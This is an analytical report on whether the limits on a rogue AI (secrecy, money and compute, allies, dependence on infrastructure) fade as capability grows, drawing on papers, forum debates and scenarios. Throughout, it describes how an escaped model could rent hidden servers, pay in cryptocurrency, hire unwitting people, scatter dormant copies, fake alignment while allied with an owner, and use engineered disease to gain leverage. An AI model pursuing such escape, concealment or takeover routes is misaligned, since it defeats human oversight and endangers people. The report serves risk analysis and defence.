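# Do the Limits on a Rogue AI Disappear as It Becomes More Capable?

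## The four limits on a rogue AI and the dispute about them

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own aims outside the control of any lawful owner or operator. The worry is about as old as computing, and Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all raised it. Policy documents usually discuss it as "loss of control", a term that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science written for governments, reserves for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Rogue AI is a wider term that also covers a single copy of a model running on a stolen account, which a technician could quickly shut down if anyone knew it was there. It can also cover activity inside the developer's own datacentre. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, uses "rogue deployment" in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* for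 a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. A rogue AI doesn't have to be conscious or malicious, but it must be acting without a person's direction, so an AI that a criminal uses to rob a bank is not rogue.

A rogue AI starts with very little, although people often call it unconstrained because it obeys no law and answers to nobody. It has no legal existence, bank account or computer of its own, and every machine it could run on belongs to someone who could switch it off. People dispute whether those handicaps still matter once the AI is far more capable than any person, and explaining the dispute requires two more terms. A rule-bound defender is a government, company or other lawful body, together with its AI systems, that keeps to law, policy and human approval while defending. The capability gap is how much more capable the attacker's AI is than the best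 AI the defenders are using. A better model doesn't narrow the gap if it goes unused because nobody has approved it for the job.

### An escaped model's first month

Suppose a copy of a leading company's best model leaves the company's servers on the first of the month. The copy is a file of weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. The file does nothing until it runs on suitable chips, so the model first needs hardware, which may be fairly easy to get. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says frontier models are small enough that a catastrophically dangerous one could very likely run on a cluster of chips that no authority monitors. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit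 concerned with the risks of new technologies, told the Associated Press how a model would do this. It would move to outside hardware and either pay for the service itself or run there without the knowledge of the people paying.

A rogue AI that rents servers needs money. If a server able to run the model rents for $20 an hour, a month costs about $14,400, which one good freelance programmer could cover. A hundred servers would cost $1.44 million a month and still be a tiny fraction of what the company that trained the model runs every day. The imagined attacker in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, spends several weeks gathering computing power in small steps and pays for some of it in cryptocurrency. Ordinary finance is harder to enter. When AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested seven leading models in 2025,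 they were good at navigating computing providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency, but they failed completely at a simulated version of the identity check that banks run on new customers. Today's models are much stronger, but the check requires a lawful identity, which greater capability doesn't give them. A model would have to forge one, steal one or find a person willing to lend theirs.

So by the second or third week the model needs people to hold the bank account, sign for equipment deliveries or replace a failed power supply. It could hire them over the internet, and they might believe they work for a small start-up whose founder avoids meeting people. These workers would be useful but hardly allies, because they would help only as long as they believed the story. A government, by contrast, has guards who know what they are guarding and will keep coming to work.

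Suppose the escaped model has reached its fourth week without a setback. It runs on rented machines in three countries but owns none of the power stations, cables or chip factories they depend on. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) calls these survival dependencies and identifies at least five: datacentres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and the generation and distribution of power. An AI would need all five to function at global scale, but only some of them to survive at local or regional scale. The escaped model can therefore get through its first month without a factory. Lasting a decade would be harder, because its chips would wear out and need replacing.

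And through all four weeks nobody must notice.

### The limits and how they interact

The story contains four limits:

1. A rogue AI needs secrecy, because people who find it will try to stop it.
2. It is short of money and computing power.
3. It lacks allies, whether human or artificial, who would help it knowingly and reliably.
4. It depends on infrastructure that other people run.

Easing one of these limits tends to tighten another, so the model can't deal with them one at a time. A copy that sits idle on a forgotten hard disk is almost impossible to find, but it is also harmless. To become dangerous, it has to rent computers, earn money, and hire and persuade people. Each of these leaves a trace, such as an invoice, a login or an employee's suspicion of a boss who never appears on camera. Defenders can make the model leave more traces. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI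 Activities* (2025) proposes strong identity checks, or proof that a customer is human, at cloud providers, online financial services and freelance work websites. It also proposes publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate with rogue AI systems. These measures are meant to limit the model's access to money, computing power and allies, but they would also make it easier to detect.

Secrecy and infrastructure are the most closely connected of the four limits. The common remark that people can always pull the plug relies on the fourth limit, infrastructure, but it also depends on the first, secrecy, because it assumes people will have found the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a shutdown works only if people identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a worse hazard. While the escaped model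 stays hidden, its dependence on other people's electricity barely limits it, because the power company sells to it like any other customer. Once somebody finds it, people could shut it down by cutting off that electricity.

A rogue AI may grow large enough to survive being discovered. The authorities can shut it down if it runs in a few datacentres, but *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* predicts that shutdown will be much more difficult if it has spread over many personal computers. Gruetzemacher adds that a contained system may leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart when containment is relaxed. The most severe class of response in Gruetzemacher's scheme is to shut down critical infrastructure such as power and accept catastrophic damage to everyone who relies on it. An AI's dependence on our infrastructure therefore gives defenders less leverage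 than it seems to, because they would have to cut off power to their own hospitals.

This makes the middle of the escaped model's growth the most dangerous period for it, when it is no longer too small to notice but may not yet be too widespread to remove. During that time, any bank clerk, network engineer or disgruntled contractor might expose it. How hard it is for the model to get through this period depends a good deal on how well people are monitoring for it. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, thinks that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind the abilities of AI systems.

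### The objection and the reply

One objection to relying on these limits is that they were learned from human offenders and depend largely on human weaknesses. A human conspirator needs accomplices because one person cannot know ten trades or work in ten places at once, while a model can run as ten copies. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that a shortage of experts has been the main thing keeping cyberattacks from having strategic effects, and expects AI to ease it. A more capable AI might also earn money faster than any firm, disguise its traffic perfectly and persuade almost anyone to do almost anything. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that once an AI can replicate, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy, economic sanctions, legal liability and even physical force may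 lose their effect. If that is right, the four limits bind only an attacker of roughly human ability and offer little reassurance about a much more capable AI.

People who make the reply can grant nearly all of that, because it describes only the attacker. Companies that can build an AI able to earn more than firms and hide better than spies will have others like it, and lawful defenders will be using them. The defenders will have far more chips than a fugitive can rent, and access to bank records and network logs that a fugitive has to steal. A hiding place that would defeat every human analyst might last only an afternoon against a hundred thousand copies of a comparable model. The defenders have legal duties that the attacker ignores, which puts them at some disadvantage. Whether they lose because of it depends on how far ahead the attacker is, which can't be determined just from knowing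 that it is superhuman.

The objection and the reply concern different quantities, so they don't directly contradict each other. The objection is about absolute ability, meaning how well the attacker performs a task such as earning a wage, finding a flaw in a program, or passing for a person on the telephone. The reply is about relative ability, meaning how well the attacker performs against an opponent who is trying to stop it.

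As a made-up example, ability could be measured on a single scale where a skilled human professional scores 100. In one world the attacker's AI scores 300 and the defenders' AI scores 290. In another the attacker scores 120 and the defenders, who have no useful AI, score 100. The attacker at 300 can do many things that the attacker at 120 cannot, which is the objection's point. Its lead over the defenders is also smaller, at 10 points rather than 20, which is the reply's point, but neither fact shows which world is safer.

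That depends partly on the limit. Earning money through honest remote work depends mostly on skill, so an attacker at 300 will manage it almost regardless of who is watching. Staying hidden also depends on how good the searchers are, so a score of 300 means little by itself. Chips need electricity regardless of the score of the model running on them.

The disagreement is therefore about whether the defenders' AI keeps up and whether they use it. The escaped model shows how easily defenders can fall behind. It escaped by copying itself, so the company still has the same model. If defenders use it, the capability gap is about zero. If they decide, very reasonably, not to trust a model that has just escaped, they fall back on an older one, and the gap opens that same day even though the attacker hasn't improved.

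### Three possible answers

The capability gap is A − D, where A is the ability of the attacker's AI and D is the ability of the best AI the defenders are using. Treating ability as a single number is a simplification, since an AI may be brilliant at intrusion and mediocre at persuasion, but it makes the positions easy to compare. There are three positions on what happens to the limits as A grows.

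One view is that the limits always bind, so the attacker cannot win at any value of A or with any gap, however large. The case for this rests on physical and mathematical constraints that even a superintelligence could not get around. Gruetzemacher wants systems built on such constraints, for example machinery that will not act without a cryptographic authorisation enforced in its hardware. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* reports similar optimism in a paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation, about protecting critical infrastructure from a hostile superintelligence. These are mostly proposals for defences that have yet to be built. Gruetzemacher's own scheme keeps a category of scenarios in which regaining control is "impossible", and building the defences is meant to move cases out of it.

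Another answer is that the limits vanish once A passes a certain point, because the attacker then wins whatever D is. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* leans this way when it questions whether deterrence could work on an AI with its own energy and computing power. However, its concern is with today's national-security arrangements. Comparing a future attacker with present defenders assumes a very large gap between A and D, so it cannot show that a high A is enough by itself to remove the limits.

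The remaining answer is that the limits outweigh the attacker's lead in capability until that lead reaches a threshold. This threshold is called the decisive gap, and at that point the attacker becomes more likely than not to win despite its remaining limits. The answer allows for both the objection and the reply, which is a point in its favour. Its weakness is that it depends on a number that nobody has measured and that probably changes with how well defenders have prepared.

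### What there is to go on

The evidence comes from laboratory tests, government-style exercises, written scenarios, formal models and historical analogies. Laboratory tests show whether a model can carry out single steps, such as copying itself or deceiving an overseer. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Models have improved a great deal since, but in August *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still described the findings as evidence about component capabilities, not evidence that current systems could cause full loss of control. Government-style exercises test the defenders' decisions. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four sessions they ran in which a simulated National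 Security Council faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Written scenarios cover events that nobody can stage. *What if Agent-4 breaks out* compares several in which AIs replicate freely across the cloud, where the early escapees are too weak to matter much and the real danger is a later, more capable one.

Real incidents have also occurred. In one, in July 2026, a system under test hacked another company, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). The word "rogue" is disputed. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents did exactly what they were trained to do and that the security around them was extremely lax. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four kinds of activity that the word tends to blur. AI agents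 have already done two of them, breaking into systems they had no right to enter and breaking out of environments meant to hold them. The other two, full escape and the infiltration of an organisation from inside, remain hypothetical.

No known AI, then, has survived anything like the imagined month, in which it would have to keep itself running on resources it found while capable defenders searched for it. This doesn't rule out an undetected case, because a rogue AI that stayed completely hidden would not appear in the record.

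## Which limits greater ability removes and which it does not

Greater ability removes limits of skill. An attacker's AI that can't earn a wage because it can't write a program anyone would buy overcomes that limit once it is good enough, even if the defenders' AI has learned the same thing. Greater ability doesn't change limits of physics and mathematics, such as the speed of light or the need to power chips. Limits set by other actors, such as the difficulty of staying hidden, remain when both sides improve by the same amount, and the attacker escapes them only by improving faster than its opponents.

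A limit of skill depends only on the AI's ability, while a limit of physics depends on neither the AI's ability nor the defenders'. A limit set by other actors depends on the difference between the two abilities, and also on how many defenders there are and what they decide to do. Most real obstacles combine these kinds of limit. For example, faking a video of a person holding a passport to pass a bank's identity check takes skill, but whether the video is accepted depends on the bank's detection software. The bank can also require a visit to a branch, which even a perfect video would not satisfy.

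### Sorting the four limits

How well a rogue AI can stay hidden depends mostly on who is looking. Greater skill removes blunders, such as reusing a password or telling two employees different stories about their boss. Skill can reduce the physical traces of computing but not eliminate them. Ten thousand H100s, a standard AI chip of the mid-2020s, draw about seven megawatts before cooling, so somebody has to sell that electricity and somebody has to get rid of the heat. Good encryption helps the AI by hiding the contents of its messages from defenders of any ability, although it doesn't hide that messages are being sent.

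Greater skill is probably enough to get a rogue AI the money for its first few servers. But it can live on honest work only if customers pay more for the work than the chips cost to run, and lawful companies will be selling the same kind of work. Suppose a model costs $20 an hour to run and competition has pushed the price of its labour down to $21. A rogue AI that pays retail rates for its chips, plus a premium to providers who ask no questions, would lose money. Ordinary competition makes honest work unprofitable for it even if nobody is hunting it, and the losses grow as competitors' own AI improves. The rogue AI could still steal, but it would then need to operate in secret again.

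It is harder to say whether greater ability would get a rogue AI the allies it needs. Skills such as fluency in forty languages and endless patience will bring it more helpers. How many more depends on whether anybody has warned the people it approaches, whether they have an AI of their own to consult, and what they stand to lose. Other AI systems might help too, but that would depend on their goals, and even a more capable recruiter can't assume that they share its own.

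Infrastructure is only partly a physical limit. Something must repair the transformers and replace the worn-out chips, but it doesn't have to be people. The dependence on people is a limit of skill and equipment, and it will last until robots can do the work.

### The case that the limits fade

*Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the best-known account of an AI overcoming these limits, in four phases. In the first, researchers build an AI that needs their help to improve. In the second, the AI becomes better than they are at designing AI and rapidly improves itself. In the third, it prepares covertly by making a long-term plan, behaving cooperatively so that nobody suspects it, talking or hacking its way out of any confinement, and gathering computing power and money. In the fourth, it is strong enough that opposition no longer matters, and it acts openly,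 perhaps with weapons it has developed in secret.

In Bostrom's scenario, the AI hides its plans only until it has enough resources to act openly. It can do this because its rapid self-improvement comes *before* the hiding, so by the time it has to deal with suspicious humans, it is already far ahead of them and of every other AI. Bostrom writes in the same chapter that an agent's power to shape the future depends on its abilities relative to those of agents with conflicting goals, though people often remember the argument as being about sheer intelligence. The scenario therefore requires a large capability gap, which the self-improvement phase is meant to create. If five companies' systems went through that phase within weeks of one another, each would have to hide its preparations from four others of nearly equal ability.

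Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take these limits seriously. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a story about a fictional AI called Sable, which escapes from the company that trained it, raises money online and gets people to work for it. Sable doesn't kill everyone straight away, because it still needs the power stations and factories that people run. Instead it releases an engineered disease. People then give AI more computing power to search for treatments and bring in robots to replace the workers they have lost, so they start to depend on AI rather than the other way round.

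Yudkowsky and Soares offer Sable as an illustration. Their argument is that a far more capable opponent will predictably win, but nobody can predict which route it will take. This is reasonable when the opponent is far more capable than everything on the other side, but it gets weaker as D approaches A. The argument also provides no way to distinguish a route nobody has thought of from one that is physically impossible. Making that distinction requires examining particular limits and asking what would break them.

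### Hiding, improving and growing at once

Bostrom's AI improves first and hides afterwards. An AI that escapes while it is roughly level with its rivals has to do both at once, and Alexey Turchin, a writer on existential risk, argues in *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* that this will slow it down badly. It has to stay hidden from people and other AIs, improve itself, and accumulate money, allies, computing power and robots. A large training run makes it easier to detect, but without one, other AIs overtake it. Gathering resources distracts it from improving and also makes it more visible. It could alternate between quiet months and busy months, but that takes time, and its rivals keep improving meanwhile. Turchin compares a rogue AI to one more AI start-up that also has to conceal who owns it and what it is for.

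The burden could be severe. As an invented example, suppose a leading company trains its next model on 100,000 chips in a month, while the rogue AI controls 1,000 chips and uses half of them to earn the rent. On the remaining 500, the same training run would take 200 months, or nearly 17 years.

One reader of Turchin's post replied that large training runs are easy to keep secret, since outsiders know no details of the runs at Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines, two well-funded AI start-ups. Turchin conceded the point but answered that the companies supplying the datacentres presumably know who their customers are. His answer seems right. The start-ups hide what they are training, but they have founders, bank accounts and landlords, so their existence is public. A rogue AI could copy them only by setting up a front company that withstands the same scrutiny, and the difficulty would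 then be finding allies rather than keeping the training run secret.

The conflict is also weaker if the rogue AI is good at theft, a case Turchin's post doesn't cover. Such an AI could steal the newest model from the company that trained it instead of training its own. This would save it the 17 years, but like an escape by copying, it would only bring the AI level with the company, and Bostrom's sequence requires an AI that is ahead.

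Turchin concludes that the AI to worry about is one that never runs away. It pretends to be aligned and joins forces with the owner of a large AI company who wants power as much as it does. Such an AI would have chips, lawyers and electricity from the start, and would have to hide only its intentions. Turchin cites billionaires' public statements that they want superintelligence and that the risks are acceptable as signs that this has begun. These statements are poor evidence, because an ambitious owner would say the same things about a perfectly obedient AI, but Turchin's strategic point doesn't depend on them.

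### Rogue copies that survive but stay small

Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argued that a rogue AI that merely survived would be a disaster, even if it never overtook its rivals. "Autonomous replication and adaptation" means that an AI copies itself from machine to machine, earns the money it needs to run and adjusts to whatever people do to stop it. If a chip costs a dollar an hour and a copy can reliably earn more than that, the copies multiply until something stops them. Eradication would be prohibitively expensive, because a single dormant copy could start the spread again. Segerie put the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60% once an AI could adapt fully, which includes hiding and resisting shutdown.

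Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, disagreed in the comments, arguing that rogue copies would live on the fringes of society and spend their effort fighting off attempts to find them. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading companies with a fraction of the computing power. If they grew big enough to spend large sums, they would also have to deceive the police. Ngo granted that a superintelligence could manage this, but thought the threat overrated for AIs around human level or slightly above it. Ngo worried more about the millions of copies that people deploy on purpose, some on very sensitive work.

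Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep control of untrusted AI, accepted much of this but had a different concern. If governments agreed to slow AI development, escaped AIs would carry on after lawful companies had stopped. Greenblatt guessed that having fairly powerful AIs at large might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work. Ngo answered that a world able to coordinate on such a slowdown could also constrain the escaped AIs, and that they would be easier to detect the more labour they had. Greenblatt was less sure, partly because defenders might have to do things that no respectable organisation would agree to, such as releasing large numbers of controlled AI agents that break the law to seize resources before the rogue ones can.

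Hjalmar Wijk, in *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*, thought that shutting down every rogue operation might be quite hard even if the world were determined to do it. An AI with money could pay people to buy graphics cards in shops or to found sham start-ups. Countries with lax rules would do business with it. If it operated as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security, a raid on one would reveal little about the others. Wijk didn't think any of this required superhuman ability.

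Wijk also checked whether a very large model could run on scattered machines. The calculation assumes a model with ten trillion parameters, spread across 20 servers that each have eight H100 chips and a connection that carries one gigabyte a second. The servers exchange 32 kilobytes for every token, or fragment of a word, that the model processes. Each connection could therefore carry the data for about 30,000 tokens a second in theory, and Wijk allowed for half of that. At 15,000 tokens a second, the chips would run at roughly 20–25% of their full speed, which Wijk called borderline but probably workable.

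The 160 chips in that example would cost about $1.4 million a year at Segerie's dollar an hour. If each copy of the model reads and writes 50 tokens a second, the chips could run about 300 copies at once, as many as the members of a sizeable criminal organisation. If the world has ten million comparable chips, these 160 are 0.0016% of the total. Wijk explicitly did not claim that rogue AIs could get 5% of the world's chips. The world could probably shut them out of most of the supply, and their position would get worse as manufacturers took more care over who received newer, better chips.

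So the commenters disagreed less than they seemed to. Surviving in hiding depends largely on skill, and present models have far more of that skill than those of 2024. An AI seeking a large share of the world's computing power would also have to outcompete other actors, and being good at hiding isn't enough for that. Small models are a little more worrying because they run on an ordinary home computer with a decent graphics card. Nobody guards those machines as closely as a datacentre guards its expensive chips, so a small AI could be nearly impossible to eradicate. But its abilities would be modest, and whether it did much damage would depend on how well everybody else had used better models to repair their software.

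### Capability and power

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, disputes an assumption behind most of these arguments, that greater capability brings greater power. Capability is what a system can do on a task, while power is its ability to change the world around it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people today hardly differ biologically from their distant ancestors but are vastly more powerful because of their tools and knowledge. On this view, a brilliant model with no tools, money or permissions is about as dangerous as a brilliant prisoner, and people can grant or refuse each increase in its power.

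*Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an essay comparing the two camps, also traces their disagreement to whether a more capable model is automatically a more powerful one. Believers in superintelligence think this is more or less true, so they concentrate on keeping control of the model. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree, and look for safety in institutions, incentives and the design of regulation. In this report's terms, they think an AI is constrained mostly by limits that other actors set.

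Intelligence alone would not get an AI a power station, but people may not refuse to give it the resources and access it needs. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* predicts that the profit motive and the race between the United States and China will speed AI past obstacles to its spread. A company that gives an AI agent its email, its payment cards and the right to change its software has deliberately turned the agent's capability into power. If the agent then starts pursuing its own aims, it already has everything an escaped model would have to struggle to get. Greenblatt raised the same worry about AI companies, which might give a model broad access to their internal systems with few controls. The model could then do serious harm there even if it were too weak to survive outside.

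Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This prediction bears directly on whether a rogue AI could gain human allies. It is easier to prove wrong than the distinction between capability and power, which does not depend on it. Experiments can test the prediction, and some have begun to.

### Alice, Bob and AIvan

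Cryptography offers the strongest support for the view that some limits last forever. In their RAND paper *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater imagine Alice sending Bob a secret message that a superintelligent AI called AIvan tries to read. They keep raising AIvan's assumed powers, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and at each stage the defenders add another protection.

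Alice first encrypts the message and keeps the key on her computer. AIvan breaks into the computer and finds the key, so Alice and Bob move their keys to devices that never connect to a network. An offline device still gives off faint electromagnetic signals, which a good enough listener could decode, so they put the devices inside Faraday cages, metal enclosures that block such signals. AIvan might then attack the encryption directly. A large quantum computer would break several widely used encryption methods, so Alice and Bob switch to post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist quantum computers. But nobody has proved that these algorithms are unbreakable, and an AI that discovers new mathematics might break them.

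The last protection is the one-time pad. Alice and Bob share a key, a string of truly random digits as long as the message. Alice adds each digit of the key to the corresponding digit of the message, Bob subtracts it, and they never reuse the key. Suppose AIvan intercepts six scrambled letters. They decrypt to ATTACK under one key and DEFEND under another, and every key is equally likely. In symbols, P(message | ciphertext) = P(message), which means that AIvan learns nothing about the message from the ciphertext except its length. Claude Shannon proved this in the 1940s, and the proof holds however intelligent AIvan is.

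AIvan can still bypass the mathematics by targeting the people who carry the key to Bob or guard it. In his "AI box" experiments of the early 2000s, Yudkowsky played a confined AI in a text conversation and persuaded some, but not all, of the human gatekeepers to let it out. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain, that an attempt may expose the AI, and that defenders can require several people to authorise an action or split a secret among several people.

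If AIvan persuades each keeper with probability p, and must persuade n of them independently, it succeeds with probability pⁿ. With five keepers, this is about 3% if p = 0.5, but 95% if p = 0.99, so the extra keepers barely help against a very persuasive AI. The real chance could be higher, because keepers with the same training and the same boss may well fall for the same lie. Adding keepers helps only to the extent that each one can resist persuasion, so this part of the defence remains a limit set by other actors, while the pad itself is a limit of mathematics.

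A published reply to the RAND work agrees that the idea is worth considering but strongly doubts that it would work at the scale needed. Human attackers have already beaten some of the recommended safeguards. For example, Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached machines that had no internet connection. More importantly, protecting a society is much harder than protecting one message. An AI that wanted to frighten humanity into submission might try to kill 1% of it, or about 80 million people, and could try to do so through nuclear or biological weapons, water supplies, food, or self-driving cars. If a country had 1,000 such weak points and each could resist an attack 99.9% of the time, the chance that all of them held would be only 37%. Hardening them would take years, which a fast-improving AI might not allow, and a weapon based on new science could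 bypass the defenses entirely.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the pad settles the matter, but Vermeer and Heitzenrater claim only that protections rooted in physics and mathematics make attacks harder and more likely to be detected, which gives defenders more time. They present even this as a hypothesis to test. The 37% figure does not account for detection. If the attacker tries the weak points one at a time and each failure carries a one-in-ten chance of discovery, it will probably be found within seven failures, long before it has tried a thousand. Attacking all the weak points at once would avoid this problem, but that requires a large, coordinated effort, which is the hardest kind for a hidden AI to mount.

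### When machines could run without people

Of the four limits, dependence on human-run infrastructure has the clearest condition for ending. It ends when machines can generate power, repair networks and make chips without depending on any person. Forecasts of when that will happen differ by well over a decade.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives one of the earliest dates for when AIs could manage without people. In the story, governments open special economic zones in 2028 where superintelligent AIs direct the building of robot factories, and the AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030, once they no longer need human workers. In 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast about a billion humanoid robots by 2050, with slow adoption until the mid-2030s. The bank was forecasting purchases, not when robots could maintain themselves, so its figures suggest a date only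 indirectly. They also assume that the economy changes at about its usual pace.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar explain in *The Industrial Explosion*, also from 2025, how the earlier dates could come about. AI would first direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Fully automated factories would come next, and could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. Later, very small machines might copy themselves much faster.

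Even if the number of humanoid robots doubled every year, a large workforce would take more than a decade to build, because so few exist now. Manufacturers shipped about 13,000 worldwide in 2025, according to a January 2026 report by the research firm Omdia. Thirteen annual doublings would turn 13,000 into 106 million by the late 2030s. The starting point could be much higher if car factories switched to making robots, as manufacturers switched to weapons in the Second World War. The world also had more than four million industrial robots by 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but most of them stay in one place, repeat one task and depend on technicians for repairs. Chips would be the hardest thing for an AI to produce without people. A single machine for printing the most advanced ones contains around 100,000 components from suppliers in many countries, and the AI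 would have to replace those suppliers as well.

Installed chips last for years, so an AI with enough robots to keep the power on and build more robots could do without a chip factory for a while. The dangerous point therefore comes before full self-sufficiency. How much earlier is guesswork, and none of these forecasts gives a probability for it.

The timing also depends very little on what a rogue AI can build in secret, because a robot factory is very hard to hide. Companies and governments will build automated mines, power plants and warehouses for ordinary commercial reasons, and a rogue AI would need only to take them over. If a power plant still needs a weekly visit from a human crew, its owners can shut it down by withholding the crew, and no software can override that. Owners lose this safeguard at each plant that stops needing a crew, whether or not any AI has gone rogue by then.

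## Whether lawful defenders with their own AI cancel the advantage

Lawful defenders with capable AI can cancel the attacker's advantage only if several conditions hold. The defenders must control far more money, chips and people than the attacker does, and they must turn those resources into protection about as well as the attacker turns its own into power. Their AI must be nearly as capable as the attacker's, they must put it to work in time, and it must be on their side. The rules they follow must also hold them back less than their extra resources help them.

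Hardly anybody disputes that the defenders would start out richer than a fugitive. The argument is about everything else on the list.

### What 99% of the world's resources would buy

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, gave the best-known version of this reply in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is roughly that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an equivalent that would gain them about as much. An unaligned AI is one whose goals differ from the ones people wanted it to have. In Christiano's example, unaligned AI starts with 1% of all resources and humans with 99%. If the assumption holds, humans can expect to keep 99% of the influence. The name comes from a game theory proof about symmetrical games, in which one player can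 always copy the other's winning plan.

Jessica Taylor worked out the mathematics behind the 99% in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In these games, players divide a fixed prize, and their shares are never negative and add up to 1. The game is symmetric, so two players who swapped places and actions would also swap shares. Taylor proved that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the prize if it knows the strategy everyone else is using.

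In the proof for k = 100, one player is the rogue AI and the other 99 are groups of humans with their own AI. Suppose the rogue AI invests in chips with a probability of 70% and in robots with a probability of 30%, and each of the 99 groups chooses independently with the same odds. All 100 players are then following the same strategy in a symmetric game, so each can expect 1/100 of the prize, and the humans together can expect 99/100. The groups don't need to coordinate, which helps because a small conspiracy can spy on a large coalition more easily than the reverse.

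The theorem guarantees the majority only its proportional share of the prize. A reader of Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition of nearly two-thirds of the players cannot secure more than half. A rogue AI would also break the theorem's conditions. The majority has to know the minority's strategy, which a rogue AI that relies on secrecy would hide. Taylor also noted that real agents are in different situations, so it isn't obvious what copying somebody's strategy would mean. For example, if the rogue AI gets its money by blackmailing a banker, 99 groups of defenders can't all blackmail the same banker, even if they wanted to. And because the prize in Taylor's game has a fixed size, no player can gain by threatening to destroy it.

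### Strategies that defenders cannot copy

Christiano doesn't claim that the assumption is true as things stand, and lists eleven ways it could fail. The most basic is that people may fail to align their AI, in which case the unaligned AI can think in ways that people have no equivalent for. Another is that human bodies are fragile. An unaligned AI could threaten to kill people with an engineered disease, and people couldn't make the same threat in return.

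Rules create a similar imbalance. A rogue AI can break into a hundred thousand home computers and use them. The law forbids a defender to do this, but the defender can rent datacentre chips, which are probably better. However, a defender has no lawful equivalent to threatening a judge's children. Defenders can therefore match an attacker fairly well while it is gathering ordinary resources, but much less well once it starts to profit from doing harm.

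Human approval is a harder case. Christiano wants the defenders' AI to be corrigible, meaning it keeps its user in control and accepts correction. The programmer Wei Dai objected in the comments that such an AI would have to respect its user's mistakes, and that people often wouldn't understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answered that the user's wishes could be broad, such as making money and leaving the user in charge of it, and that the AI would be as good as any unaligned AI at judging which resources to acquire. Dai suspected that Christiano was treating the user's wishes as narrow when arguing that the AI was safe and as broad when arguing that it was competitive. Christiano denied this, and they didn't resolve the disagreement.

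Dai seems to have found a real trade-off. If people approve every step, they slow their AI down. An AI that writes a software repair in two minutes and then waits four hours for approval spends more than 99% of its time waiting. People can avoid this delay by approving only the general aim, but then they have to trust the AI to pursue that aim in a way they would accept.

A clever opponent may also be able to change what people want. Dai worried that unaligned AIs might take advantage of human errors, and Christiano worried that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Defenders would find it hard to change the goals of an AI that had learned to protect those goals from retraining.

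### Both sides get the new technology

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a more concrete version of Christiano's argument in *My response to AI 2027*. He was criticising the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI called Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, waits until almost everybody carries them, and sets them off with a chemical spray. Buterin objects that the attacker's powers grow enormously while everyone else's stay roughly the same, even though people in the scenario cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that a civilisation that can do that should be able to protect itself from germs better than ours can.

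Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps can already clean indoor air, and Buterin guesses that they could divide the spread of an airborne disease by 4. Tests that tell people within hours that they have an infection might divide it by another 3, and a modest boost to the immune system would divide it by another 1.5, for a total of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20 and concludes that even measles would stop spreading. That is true only near the top of the range. By the usual estimate, a person with measles infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. Dividing by 18 brings this to between 0.7 and 1, so the outbreak dies out or roughly holds steady, but dividing by 10 leaves it between 1.2 and 1.8, so the outbreak grows.

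Buterin has a better argument against the quiet part of the attack. Machines that continually sequence the genetic material in air or sewage could detect an unfamiliar virus before anyone fell ill, even if the attack used several viruses that were each harmless alone. He admits that this wouldn't stop killer drones the size of mosquitoes, and that a full biological war would still be extremely dangerous. But a good chance of partial failure might be enough to deter an AI that already has a powerful position, because it would have a lot to lose.

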